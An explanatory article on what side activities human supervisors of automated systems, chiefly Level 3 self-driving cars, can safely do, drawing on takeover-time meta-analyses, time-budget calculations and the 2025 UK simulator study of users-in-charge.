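# What a human supervisor may do while an AI system acts on its own

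## What a rule on supervisors' activities has to settle

Many automated systems now work for long stretches without anyone operating them, while a person, the supervisor, remains responsible for stepping in if something goes wrong. Some cars drive themselves along motorways, trading programs place and cancel orders, and coding agents (AI programs that write, run and correct software) complete whole programming tasks. The supervisor often has little to do. Laws, technical standards and company policies govern how supervisors may use that time, including whether a driver may watch a film or a developer may leave for lunch. Anything a supervisor does that is not supervising is a side activity. Driving researchers call it a non-driving-related activity (NDRA). *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a report by the International Organization for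 Standardization (ISO), uses the term "non-driving-related task" (NDRT) only for activities with a specific goal.

Whether a supervisor can safely read a magazine depends on whether the system warns her when she needs to act, and on how long she has to respond. If her car steers and controls its own speed but can miss a stopped lorry without warning, nobody is checking for the lorry while she reads. If the car does all the driving on the motorway and sounds an alarm some seconds before it reaches the limit of what it can handle, reading may do no harm, provided she hears the alarm and has proper control of the car before the seconds run out. With a coding agent that halts before any risky command and stays halted until she allows it, she can finish the magazine, go home and answer in the morning.

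The same reading by a supervisor can be more or less dangerous, depending on who has to notice a problem, how much time remains after that, and what the system does if she never looks up.

### Watching and standing by

In the car that can miss the lorry, her job is constant monitoring, so she must watch the road and the system and notice trouble unprompted. In the car with the alarm, she is standing by, which means she doesn't have to watch but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal that the human must resume control.

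The usual terms for these roles in cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels by what the system does and what remains for the human.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
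| 0, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Nothing sustained |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and monitors constantly | No assured fallback |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Monitors constantly | No assured fallback, though some cars brake to a stop |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Stands by | May stop the car in its lane; cannot always reach a safer place |
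| 4, high automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Travels as a passenger | Brings the car to a stable stop by itself |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could manage | Travels as a passenger | Brings the car to a stable stop by itself |

For side activities, the important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. SAE compares the Level 3 driver to a person who notices a telephone ringing without having watched the telephone, because the driver can pick up a takeover request without having watched the road. SAE calls this capacity receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. Receptivity covers a little more than takeover requests. The driver has to respond if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, whether or not a request follows, but nobody expects the driver to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

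A level describes the feature in use, and one car may have features at several levels. A driver can switch from Level 1 cruise control to a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and back on a single trip, so a rule that permits magazines "in a Level 3 car" would also permit them for much of the time the driver is still driving. The driver's conduct doesn't change the role either. Someone who ignores the road with a Level 1 feature running is, in SAE's terms, still the driver and is neglecting the job. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, likewise says that at Levels 0 to 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

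J3016 describes roles but imposes no duties, so a driver who reads while the car drives itself does not violate it. Only a law or a contract can turn the description into an obligation. The research literature does not always distinguish these roles. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, group Levels 1, 2 and 3 as "partially automated driving" and write that drivers must monitor the vehicle throughout, which SAE does not require at Level 3. Results from participants told to watch the road may not apply to people who are free to read.

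### What happens to attention

A supervisor who steps in needs situational awareness, a concept that the psychologist Mica Endsley introduced. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain takeovers. Situational awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver perceives a van in the mirror, understands that it is overtaking, and anticipates that it will fill the next lane in two seconds. For a developer, the equivalents might be seeing which files the agent has changed, understanding why, and anticipating what the next command will do to them.

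People are bad at the constant monitoring that is supposed to keep all this fresh. When they watch for rare signals, they miss more of them as the watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory work on it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that he found a robust decline after the first half hour, for both sights and sounds. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

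According to McWilliams and Ward, most of the loss comes earlier, in the first 15 minutes, and performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. They also cite an analysis of one car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 130 km/h, that is roughly once every two to three hours, so most of the decline would happen long before the driver had to act.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a signal from its background (a loss of sensitivity), or may want more evidence before responding (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate take seriously a simpler possibility, that the person stops attending to the display for part of a long watch. The distinction matters in practice because a camera can detect a driver who looks away but will have trouble detecting one who faces the road while thinking about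 something else.

Banning every side activity does not solve this, because boredom is part of the problem. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification on Level 2 cars, reports that drivers may take up other activities to relieve the boredom of supervising, which draws their attention further from the road. It also warns that long automated drives can put people to sleep unless they take breaks or do something that keeps them alert. Reading a magazine is the wrong remedy for a driver who must watch the road, but for one who only has to answer an alarm, it could conceivably be better than nodding off while watching the road, although the evidence on how drowsiness affects takeovers is mixed.

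### From the request to control of the car

When the takeover request sounds, the woman with the magazine in the car has to notice it, put the magazine down, rebuild her awareness of the traffic, decide what to do, and do it. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues' review of 71 experimental papers, divides this process into three stages. In the orientation stage, the driver's attention moves from the side activity to the road. The initialization stage leads to the first deliberate steering or braking, and the execution stage lasts until the manoeuvre ends.

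Rebuilding awareness is the hardest of the five steps to see from outside. Hands can return to the wheel almost by reflex, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites research in which the time to get physically ready hardly varied between takeover situations. It therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car where a hidden human imitated the automation. The assessors needed to take in their surroundings at once and to know why the car had issued the request. A driver who hears only an alarm knows she must hurry but may not know what to look for.

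The time between the request and the moment when the human must be in control is the time budget. Write *B* for the budget and *T* for the time that all five steps take:

*T* = noticing + putting down + rebuilding awareness + deciding + acting

Standing by is safe if *B* is greater than *T*. Otherwise, safety depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when nobody responds. A rule on side activities can be judged by whether it ensures that *B* is greater than *T* or that the fallback is safe.

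At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in 10 seconds, the time allowed in the United Nations rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver reading a magazine needs 1 second to notice the request to take over, 1.5 to put the magazine down, 4 to work out what is around her, 1 to decide on a lane change and 3 to complete it. That takes 10.5 seconds, during which the car travels 379 metres. If a crash blocks the lane 361 metres ahead, she needs 18 metres more than she has. If she had no magazine to put down and the other times stayed the same, she would finish in 9 seconds and get past the crash.

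The sum slightly overstates the time she needs, since the steps overlap and her eyes can go to the road while her hands are still busy. A car may also slow down after issuing a request, which gives her more time. Even at a steady 80 km/h, it would take about 16 seconds to cover the same 361 metres. But experimenters commonly stop timing at the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, so a published takeover time leaves out most of the driver's action, and a time budget that only just covers it is too short.

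Drivers also differ in how long they need to take over, and the slow ones matter most. Liang and colleagues point out that some people need far more time than average, so a budget based on the average is too short for them. They propose an adaptive budget, equal to a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Marberger and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017. According to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), they measured a driver's availability as the budget minus the time a safe takeover requires, roughly *B* − *T*. A budget can also be too long. In the review by Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time but then get worse, possibly in part because drivers take a very early request for a false alarm.

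Where *B* is too small, safety depends entirely on the fallback, which is weak at Level 3. SAE International describes the car making a controlled stop in its own path if the driver fails to respond for a prolonged time. Some Level 3 features can pull onto a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is less dangerous than an uncontrolled one, but it is still a hazard.

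The other two settings are the extremes of the same inequality. Under constant monitoring there may be no request, so the time is counted from when the hazard appears, and there is no limit on how long someone absorbed in a magazine may take to notice it. With the coding agent, *B* is as long as the developer likes and the fallback is to do nothing, but only if the agent halts before the command that does the damage. When the developer returns, she must still go through the steps between noticing and acting, which she skips if she allows the command without reading it.

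### Four ways to write the rule

The most obvious form is a list of allowed or banned activities. A list is easy to learn and can be easy to enforce, since a police officer can see a telephone through a car window. ISO's 2020 report records that sleeping and leaving the driver's seat are commonly regarded as unacceptable at Levels 2 and 3. But a list leaves the supervisor to decide about everything it omits, and about how absorbed to become in what it allows. It also regulates only the activity, although the time needed to take over depends on other things as well. Azimi and colleagues had drivers in a simulator meet either a pedestrian or a crash scene while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the task did, and manoeuvres were longer and more variable for the pedestrian. Conversation and memory tasks load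 the mind more than the eyes or hands, so the experiment does not show that reading a magazine is acceptable, but it does suggest that no list of activities can settle *T* by itself.

A legislator can instead require an ability, and let the driver do anything that leaves her "able to resume control". Such a rule covers devices that haven't been invented yet and directly addresses what matters, but it leaves nearly all the judgement to the supervisor. She has to estimate her own *T*, which she has probably never measured, and compare it with a *B* that she may not know. She gets no sign that she has guessed wrong until an alarm sounds, and a court may end up deciding after a crash whether she was able to resume control. For constant monitoring, the equivalent rule is a duty to stay attentive. Mackworth's finding about urging people to attend is discouraging for such a rule. The threat of a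 fine may be more effective than an experimenter's urging, but the task would still be monotonous.

Limits built into the machine take some decisions away from the supervisor. A Level 3 system should engage only in the conditions it was designed for, such as dense traffic on a motorway, and that restriction keeps *T* and *B* within a known range. A maker could also have the car's own screen stop a film when the request sounds, or program a coding agent so that it cannot delete a database without approval. Such limits need no policing where they apply, but they cannot stop a driver from reading a magazine or using a handheld phone, so those decisions remain with the supervisor.

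The remaining form is availability monitoring, in which cameras or sensors automatically check that the supervisor can respond. The activity then matters less than its effect, since a driver may read until the system detects closed eyes or an empty seat. The manufacturer or regulator, rather than the supervisor, chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold. ISO's 2025 specification divides a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving and the intention to intervene. Sensors can measure alertness and posture, but intention is much harder to measure, and the driver still decides whether to act. In a test-track study that the specification cites, 21 of 76 participants crashed into an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so all 21 would have passed a check on gaze and grip. When asked why they had not reacted, they said they had trusted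 the car to avoid the obstacle.

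## Studies of how long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control from automated cars, nearly always in simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself along a simulated motorway while the participant reads, types or does nothing. After some minutes an alarm sounds, perhaps because two crashed vehicles block the lane ahead, and the computer records when the participant first brakes or steers.

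*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time in a single experimental condition ranged from 0.69 seconds, when participants only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.79 seconds, when the car counted down from 60. The mean over all 520 conditions was 2.72 seconds. Because this is an average of averages, it doesn't show whether a time budget of 10 seconds is enough for slow drivers.

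When two experiments give different times, anything that differed between them could be the cause, from the sound of the alarm to the age of the participants. Zhang and colleagues used three methods to deal with this. First, they compared pairs of conditions within single studies, such as the same drive with and without a device in the hand, where a difference in times can reasonably be attributed to the condition that changed. Few studies make any one such comparison, though. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with the average times across all the conditions. This uses far more data, but the correlations can reflect coincidences in how the research is done. For instance, simple simulators tend to be in universities, where the participants are mostly students. Third, they fitted a statistical model that uses every condition at once, adjusts each feature for the others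 and allows for some studies producing generally slower times than others.

The table gives the main results of the paired comparisons and the model. The model's figures start from a baseline of 2.15 seconds, for a Level 3 driver in an urgent situation who is looking at something without using their hands when an audible alarm sounds.

| Change | Paired comparisons within studies | Model |
|---|---|---|
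| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing something visual, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having more time (or less urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not included |
| Alert with sound rather than a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Alert with vibration | −1.41 s against a visual alert alone | −0.35 s when added to sound |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
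| Older age | No consistent effect | No significant effect |

The two figures for a handheld device differ partly because the model's baseline is an emergency, when drivers take over faster. In the model, a device lengthens the takeover by about 26 per cent whatever the starting point, which is 0.56 seconds in an emergency and about 0.9 seconds when nothing is urgent. The paired comparisons for sound, vibration and traffic rest on five or fewer studies each, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size. Activities that involved only listening or thinking had no significant effect in the model.

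The lack of an age effect is surprising, since simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in what they are doing. Results vary between experiments. Among those that Liang and colleagues list, one found no significant difference between age groups, while in another, older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to resume control and younger ones took 3.61.

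The 2.72-second mean also combines drivers who were monitoring a Level 2 car with drivers who were standing by. In the model, those monitoring took over about half a second sooner. Most of the conditions involved Level 3 or above, so including the Level 2 drivers lowers the mean only slightly.

### Hands, eyes and mind

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, pooled only Level 3 experiments to find out whether holding an object, such as a magazine, delays drivers more than looking at it. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual times spread around the mean. Having to put something away lengthened takeovers by 0.63 standard deviations, and visual activities lengthened them by 0.33 compared with non-visual ones. If the standard deviation is 2 seconds, those effects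 are about 1.3 and 0.7 seconds. Doing anything active, compared with just monitoring, lengthened takeovers by 0.66 standard deviations.

Shi and Bengler's explanation comes from laboratory research on task switching. Some activities let a driver begin the steps of a takeover before the request comes. A driver listening to an audiobook can already see the slow lorry in front when the alarm sounds, and her hands are free, whereas a driver who is reading has not begun any of these steps. Shi and Bengler also expected drivers to switch faster between activities that make similar mental demands, but they found only a very small effect (0.10 standard deviations).

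It is less clear that looking at a page is harmful in itself. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, points out that participants with a non-visual task could look at the road while they did it. The experiments may have measured the benefit of seeing the road rather than the harm of using the eyes for something else. An experimenter could separate the two by blocking every participant's view until the alarm sounds. The distinction has some practical value for rule-makers, because if the benefit comes from seeing the road, a driver who listens to something while staring into her lap has no advantage over one who reads.

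*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that drivers took longer to resume control when their hands were busy. It sorted activities by whether they were visual, auditory, mental or motoric (requiring movement). Activities that were both visual and mental lengthened takeovers, and those that were also motoric lengthened them more. Most of the seven other factors it tested for an influence on this effect made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their own results that drivers should not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted or head-up display could be safer.

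### What people choose to do

Surveys have asked people what they would do in a self-driving car, but when a survey offers a list of answers, the results depend partly on what its writer thought to include. Shi and Frey (2021), in *Non-Driving-Related Tasks During Level 3 Automated Driving Phases*, took people for a drive instead. They used a converted Volkswagen with a second set of controls in the back, behind tinted glass. The participant sat in the driver's seat and pressed a button that seemed to start the automation, but a hidden human driver took over. Researchers call this the Wizard-of-Oz method.

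In the first experiment, participants rode in the car on German motorways and afterwards named three to five things they would do if their own car had the system. Reading was the most common answer, followed by using a smartphone and by eating and drinking. Shi reports that five of the 39 participants named sleeping, although they had just ridden in a car whose driver must be ready to respond. In the second experiment, on a test track, participants brought their own activities and cameras recorded them. Smartphones and reading took up most of the time. Looking out of the window made up 39 per cent of the separate activities but only 6 per cent of the time. Nobody slept, perhaps only because the drive was too short or too exciting. One participant in 20 slept in a simulator study that Shi cites.

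People usually hold a phone or a book, so the most popular activities are also among those that lengthen a takeover most. A rule that allows "reading" without specifying what the driver may read from permits both the kind of reading that allows a quicker takeover and the kind that leads to a slower one. Preferences may also change with road conditions. In *Drivers' engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, Liu, Madigan and colleagues link the amount of side activity to the car's speed and the traffic around it.

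The hidden driver also let researchers time takeovers in a moving car. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, Shi and Bengler (2022) put 36 people in a staged traffic jam on a test track while they played Tetris, watched a nature film, or read a text and typed a summary of it. Each activity lasted about 15 minutes. The takeover request sounded when the car in front sped up beyond 60 km/h, the limit of the supposed automation. After the request, participants took an average of 5.7 seconds to press the button that switched the automation off if they had been playing Tetris, 6.8 seconds if they had been reading and typing, and 7.0 seconds if they had been watching the film.

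Shi and Bengler had predicted that drivers would do better after playing Tetris than after watching a film, even though the game demands constant attention, because Tetris resembles driving in requiring quick responses to moving shapes. But the devices differed too. Participants played Tetris on a tablet but watched and typed on a convertible laptop, which may simply be more awkward to put away. The effect of similarity was also small in the meta-analysis, so this one experiment is a weak reason to recommend video games to drivers.

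### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

All three activities on the test track produced times far above the 2.72-second average. The participants believed that the jam was clearing and had no reason to expect an obstacle, so they had little reason to hurry. In the studies they pooled, Zhang and colleagues found that the time available was among the strongest influences on the time taken. They explain this with a distinction from research on braking, between how fast a driver can respond and how fast she wants to. With seconds to spare, she checks her mirrors or moves her seat before taking the wheel. According to TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), some drivers use all the time they have, sometimes to finish what they were doing.

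Drivers who have more time to resume control usually take longer, but they use only a small part of the extra time. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average, so a budget five times as long added only about a second. Part of that difference may come from how researchers calculate the averages. A driver with a 3-second budget who has not reacted after 3 seconds has reached the obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues note that averages leave out people who never respond. The average for a short budget therefore cannot include long takeover times, however slow the drivers are.

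Experiments measure how long a driver took to resume control, which can be longer than she needed. This makes it harder to compare *T*, the time a driver needs, with *B*, the time she has. A driver who took nine seconds without hurrying might have managed in five, so a regulator who treats unhurried times as the fastest possible will set *B* too long. Basing *B* on times from emergencies is more dangerous, because those times show how soon people can operate the controls and don't allow for the time a driver needs to find out what is happening.

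### The slow end of the distribution

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions. When the average takeover time increases, the slowest drivers therefore tend to be delayed by more than the increase in the average suggests.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that takeover times have a mean *m* of 4 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 2 seconds, and that they follow a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution the logarithms of the times form the familiar bell curve, and the times themselves bunch at the quick end and trail off in a long tail of slow ones. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times usually lean this way, though the exact shape is an assumption. The bell curve of the logarithms has a standard deviation σ and a mean μ given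 by

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

With these figures, σ is 0.472 and μ is 1.275. The logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.275)/0.472 = 2.18 standard deviations above the mean. About 1.5 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 1.5 per cent of drivers need more than 10 seconds.

If every driver is holding a telephone and this raises the mean by 1.3 seconds, roughly the effect in the paired comparisons, with the standard deviation growing in proportion from 2 to 2.65 seconds, then σ stays the same and μ becomes 1.556. On the logarithmic scale, ten seconds is now 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, and 5.7 per cent of drivers need longer. That is almost four times as many as before, although the mean rose by only a third. If the standard deviation had stayed at 2 seconds, the share would have been 2.7 per cent.

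To bring the share of late takeovers back down to 1.5 per cent, the car would have to give 13.25 seconds' notice. A 1.3-second increase in the average takeover time therefore requires 3.25 seconds more notice. At 130 km/h the car covers 117 metres in that time, so it has to recognise situations it cannot handle that much further ahead. Banning phone use may be cheaper than building sensors that can do this.

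The test-track data fit the calculation fairly well. Shi and Bengler logged 94 takeovers, with a mean of 6.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds. A log-normal distribution with those values puts 8 per cent of the takeovers, or about eight, beyond 10 seconds, which matches the eight they recorded. A normal distribution would put seven there, so the match doesn't prove that takeover times are log-normally distributed. The eight late takeovers came from only five of the 36 drivers, so some drivers may be habitually slow and miss the deadline repeatedly.

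Liang and colleagues found that experimenters have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the typical takeover time in each experiment left an average margin of 6 seconds. If a regulator required the average takeover time plus 6 seconds, drivers without the telephone would have 10 seconds, and 1.5 per cent would be late. Drivers with the telephone would have 11.3 seconds, but 3.3 per cent would be late, more than twice the share for the same margin. Liang and colleagues also found that the recommended budgets tend to include longer margins where takeover times are longer.

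A better rule would set the share of drivers allowed to be late and derive the time budget from it. That requires good data on slow drivers, but most papers publish only a mean and a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to release the time of every takeover, and warn that their own analysis cannot establish what budget is safe. Crashes may come from cases too rare to appear in an experiment of ordinary size. On the curve above, one takeover in a thousand takes longer than 15 seconds, even without the telephone. Some drivers will miss any budget a regulator chooses and will need the fallback.

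### When a fast takeover is a bad one

One of Shi and Bengler's participants, a 27-year-old student, was typing on a laptop in the dark and the rain when the takeover request sounded. The student put the laptop in a box on the passenger seat, placed both hands on the wheel and switched the automation off after 6.2 seconds, slightly faster than the experiment's average. The student then could not reach the accelerator because the seat was still in its rear position. An inflatable car stood in the lane ahead. The student reached under the seat to pull it forward and, while it was still sliding, steered round the car and back again with one hand on the wheel, without looking in a side mirror either time.

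A table of takeover times can count a takeover as a success even when the driver had difficulties. In one experiment, 13 of the 28 participants whose video could be analysed did at least one of three things after taking control: they moved the seat, switched off the interior light, or went round the obstacle without looking at the next lane. Another risk was collision, and one participant would have hit the obstacle, an inflatable car, if a hidden driver had not intervened. The car was moving at traffic-jam speed, and the participants had received individual instruction and completed four practice laps.

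A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered violently. TRL describes a period of recalibration in which drivers may drift across lane markings during the first few seconds of manual driving. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but they might still help a driver choose the right manoeuvre. Bazilinskyy and colleagues' driving assessors wanted that kind of explanation.

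The quality of a driver's takeover is harder to measure than the time it takes. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators in the literature, with no agreed standard among them. A common one is the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. A driver can score well on it by braking hard, which is uncomfortable for her and unwelcome to the driver behind. Because quality is hard to measure, the meta-analyses offer little evidence on whether people drive safely after reading, which is what rule-makers most want to know. Shi and Bengler warn against drawing any conclusion about quality from their meta-analysis. The British government's 97-person study, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, was designed to measure awareness itself.

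### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they can't be hurt and may not hurry, so Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the effects more than the number of seconds. Results from real cars also differ widely. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, while drivers on Shi and Bengler's test track took 6.5 seconds. Differences in urgency, and in which action ends the timing, probably account for much of this gap. Whether the test takes place on a track or in real traffic may matter less. In an earlier study with a hidden driver, which Shi and Bengler list for comparison, participants took 3.62 seconds on a test track and 3.58 in real traffic.

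The participants also knew that a request was coming. In 92 of the 129 studies, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, and people were a full second faster on their second takeover. They were also about half a second faster when they could predict the request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule. A driver who has had no request in three weeks has neither advantage. Long experience may not restore them, since a driver who has answered a hundred harmless requests could easily stop hurrying.

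Most experiments have also taken place in real or simulated daylight. Shi and Bengler tested half their participants after dark, and that half took 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer to resume control, depending on the activity. With 18 people in each group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the paired comparisons of age, the older groups averaged about 70 at most, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80.

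Recent experiments have begun to vary the situation on the road as well as the driver's activity. For example, *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, by Azimi and colleagues, compares motorway and city driving, with drivers who listened to music, watched a video or summarised the news. The study had 18 participants, enough to detect a large difference between activities but far too few to show how slow the slowest drivers are.

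The most serious gap in these studies is sleepiness. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the drive in their analysis because too few papers reported them. Drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to resume control, but that figure comes from five or fewer studies, and a volunteer with closed eyes is not necessarily asleep. Shi and Bengler cite research that supports ISO's warning about drivers who have nothing to keep them alert. A 15-minute test will measure the second or so it takes to put down a magazine, but it is much less likely to show the effect of dozing off after an hour with nothing to do.

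## The 2025 British simulator study of drivers' activities

The British government wanted to know which side activities it could allow a driver who is standing by, and experiments that mostly recorded takeover times could not answer that question. It commissioned a study from Lacuna, a research agency, which worked with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The Department for Transport published the results in January 2025 as *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*. In British law, a user-in-charge is someone who sits at the controls of a self-driving car but is not driving it. The researchers wanted to find out which activities, if any, would still let such a person take over safely within the 10 seconds that the UN rules allow.

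### Eight drives each

The researchers recruited 97 people and analysed the data of 87, of whom 63 took part at UCL and 24 at Loughborough. Each person sat in a real car body in front of large screens and made eight drives. The car drove itself for two to four minutes, then beeped and displayed the words "Take control of vehicle". Participants had up to 30 seconds to take control, and then drove by hand for another 30 seconds.

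In the roadworks scenario, the car was travelling at 68 mph in light traffic when it issued the request, about 100 metres before a roadworks sign. About 20 seconds later a gantry showed a 50 mph limit, so the driver had to slow down. In the congestion scenario, the car was moving at 37 mph in a queue that began to clear, and the driver had to speed up with the other traffic. There was no obstacle in the road in either scenario.

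On two of the drives, one in each scenario, participants had nothing to do. On the other six they watched a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, solved a wordsearch or sudoku with a pen, sipped water from a lidded cup, or pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls from a bag to a cup holder strapped to the chest. Each person did each activity only once.

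The researchers left the instructions vague to see what people would do naturally. They told participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so", but did not mention the 10-second rule or explain what to do with the phone or the magazine when the request came.

### Takeover times

Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 to 5.3 seconds, somewhat above the 2.72-second mean in the pooled experiments. The table also shows the share of participants who fully stopped the activity and put away what they were using.

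| Activity | Average takeover time, UCL | Average takeover time, Loughborough | Fully put away, UCL | Fully put away, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12.1% | 82.6% |
| Wordsearch or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| Film on a cradled phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| "Popcorn" | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81.4% | 79.2% |
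| Water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Nothing, roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |
| Nothing, congestion | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |

Few of these differences in time are statistically significant. In the researchers' model, which compares each activity with the film, takeovers were about 22 per cent shorter after drinking water and 26 to 27 per cent shorter after doing nothing. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Takeovers after Tetris were the slowest on average at both sites, but in the model they took only 8 per cent longer than after the film, which could be due to chance. Takeovers took about 7 per cent longer in the roadworks scenario than in congestion, a difference that was only just significant.

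In the detailed results, magazine readers took about as long to take over as film watchers, and their times were more spread out than those for most other activities. The slowest takeover in the data, at 24.4 seconds, was by a magazine reader. These results don't support the executive summary's claim that magazine readers took over more quickly and consistently.

The researchers give no figure for the share of takeovers that lasted longer than 10 seconds. They write that most participants were within the limit and also that many took far longer. The share can be estimated with the log-normal curve from the previous section. For Tetris at UCL, a mean of 4.58 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.18 give σ = 0.627 and μ = 1.325, which implies that about 6 per cent of takeovers lasted longer than 10 seconds. The estimate is also about 6 per cent for the film and the magazine, 5 per cent for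 the popcorn, and between 1 and 3 per cent for the puzzle, the water and the drives with no activity. The curve fits the middle of the data well (it predicts a median of 3.76 seconds for Tetris, and the actual median was 3.74), but it may not fit the slow end. The true shares may well be higher, because the researchers excluded drives in which the participant took more than 30 seconds or never took over.

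### Driving with the film still playing

Cameras in the car recorded what people did with their hands. Many film watchers took control without pausing the film, or tried to pause it, gave up and drove. Tetris players put the phone on the passenger seat with the music still playing, then kept glancing at it or reached over to try again to turn the music off. Puzzle solvers sometimes drove off holding the pen, though a few at UCL put the lid back on first.

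At UCL, the median takeover time was 3.47 seconds for film watchers and 3.50 for magazine readers. However, 84.5 per cent of the film watchers had not stopped the film, while 90.3 per cent of the readers had laid the magazine on the passenger seat. Most readers' times therefore included the step of putting the activity down, which is part of the sum in the first section, but most film watchers' times did not. A regulator who looked only at speed would rate the two activities as about equal, even though a film watcher may take over quickly with the film's sound and picture still running beside the steering wheel at 68 mph.

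The researchers plausibly suggest that phone users were quick because they skipped this step, but do not compare the times of people who stopped the film with those of people who left it running. The difference in timing between the two sites probably has more to do with how each site measured a takeover than with whether people put the phone away. Loughborough participants put the handheld phone away far more often and took 0.67 seconds longer, but they also took 0.76 seconds longer after drinking water, even though people at both sites put the cup back about equally often.

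The study also set a stricter standard for the phone than for the magazine. A magazine counted as fully put away once it was on the passenger seat, but the phone had to be on the seat with the game paused. Not all of the 88 per cent of UCL participants who failed with Tetris were driving with a phone in their hands. Clare Mutzenich, who led the study, says in Safety Management's *A visit to the Transport Safety Research Centre* that with the film "they were driving and still watching". Eye-tracking data suggest that long viewing was uncommon. From the request to the end of the drive, participants looked at their activity for an average of 0.5 seconds at UCL and 0.9 at Loughborough. Those averages cover all the activities, though, so a few people could have watched the film for much longer.

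The large gap between the sites in how many people shut down the game remains unexplained, but the takeover procedure may have contributed. At UCL, participants took over by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel more than five degrees. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then pressed a button to give them control. Having to declare themselves ready may have reminded them that Tetris was still running. If so, a car that asked for a deliberate confirmation might get more drivers to put their phones away, though they would take over slightly later. The sites hardly differed for the magazine, cup, popcorn or puzzle, so any such effect would be specific to phones.

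### After the takeover

The researchers also measured how long drivers took to do what the situation required, which in congestion was to reach 45 mph. Compared with doing nothing, drivers took 2.5 seconds longer to reach that speed after playing Tetris and 1.5 seconds longer after watching the film. The magazine, puzzle and popcorn made no significant difference. This is the best evidence that the phone activities did some harm that takeover times don't measure, because the timing began only when the driver touched the controls.

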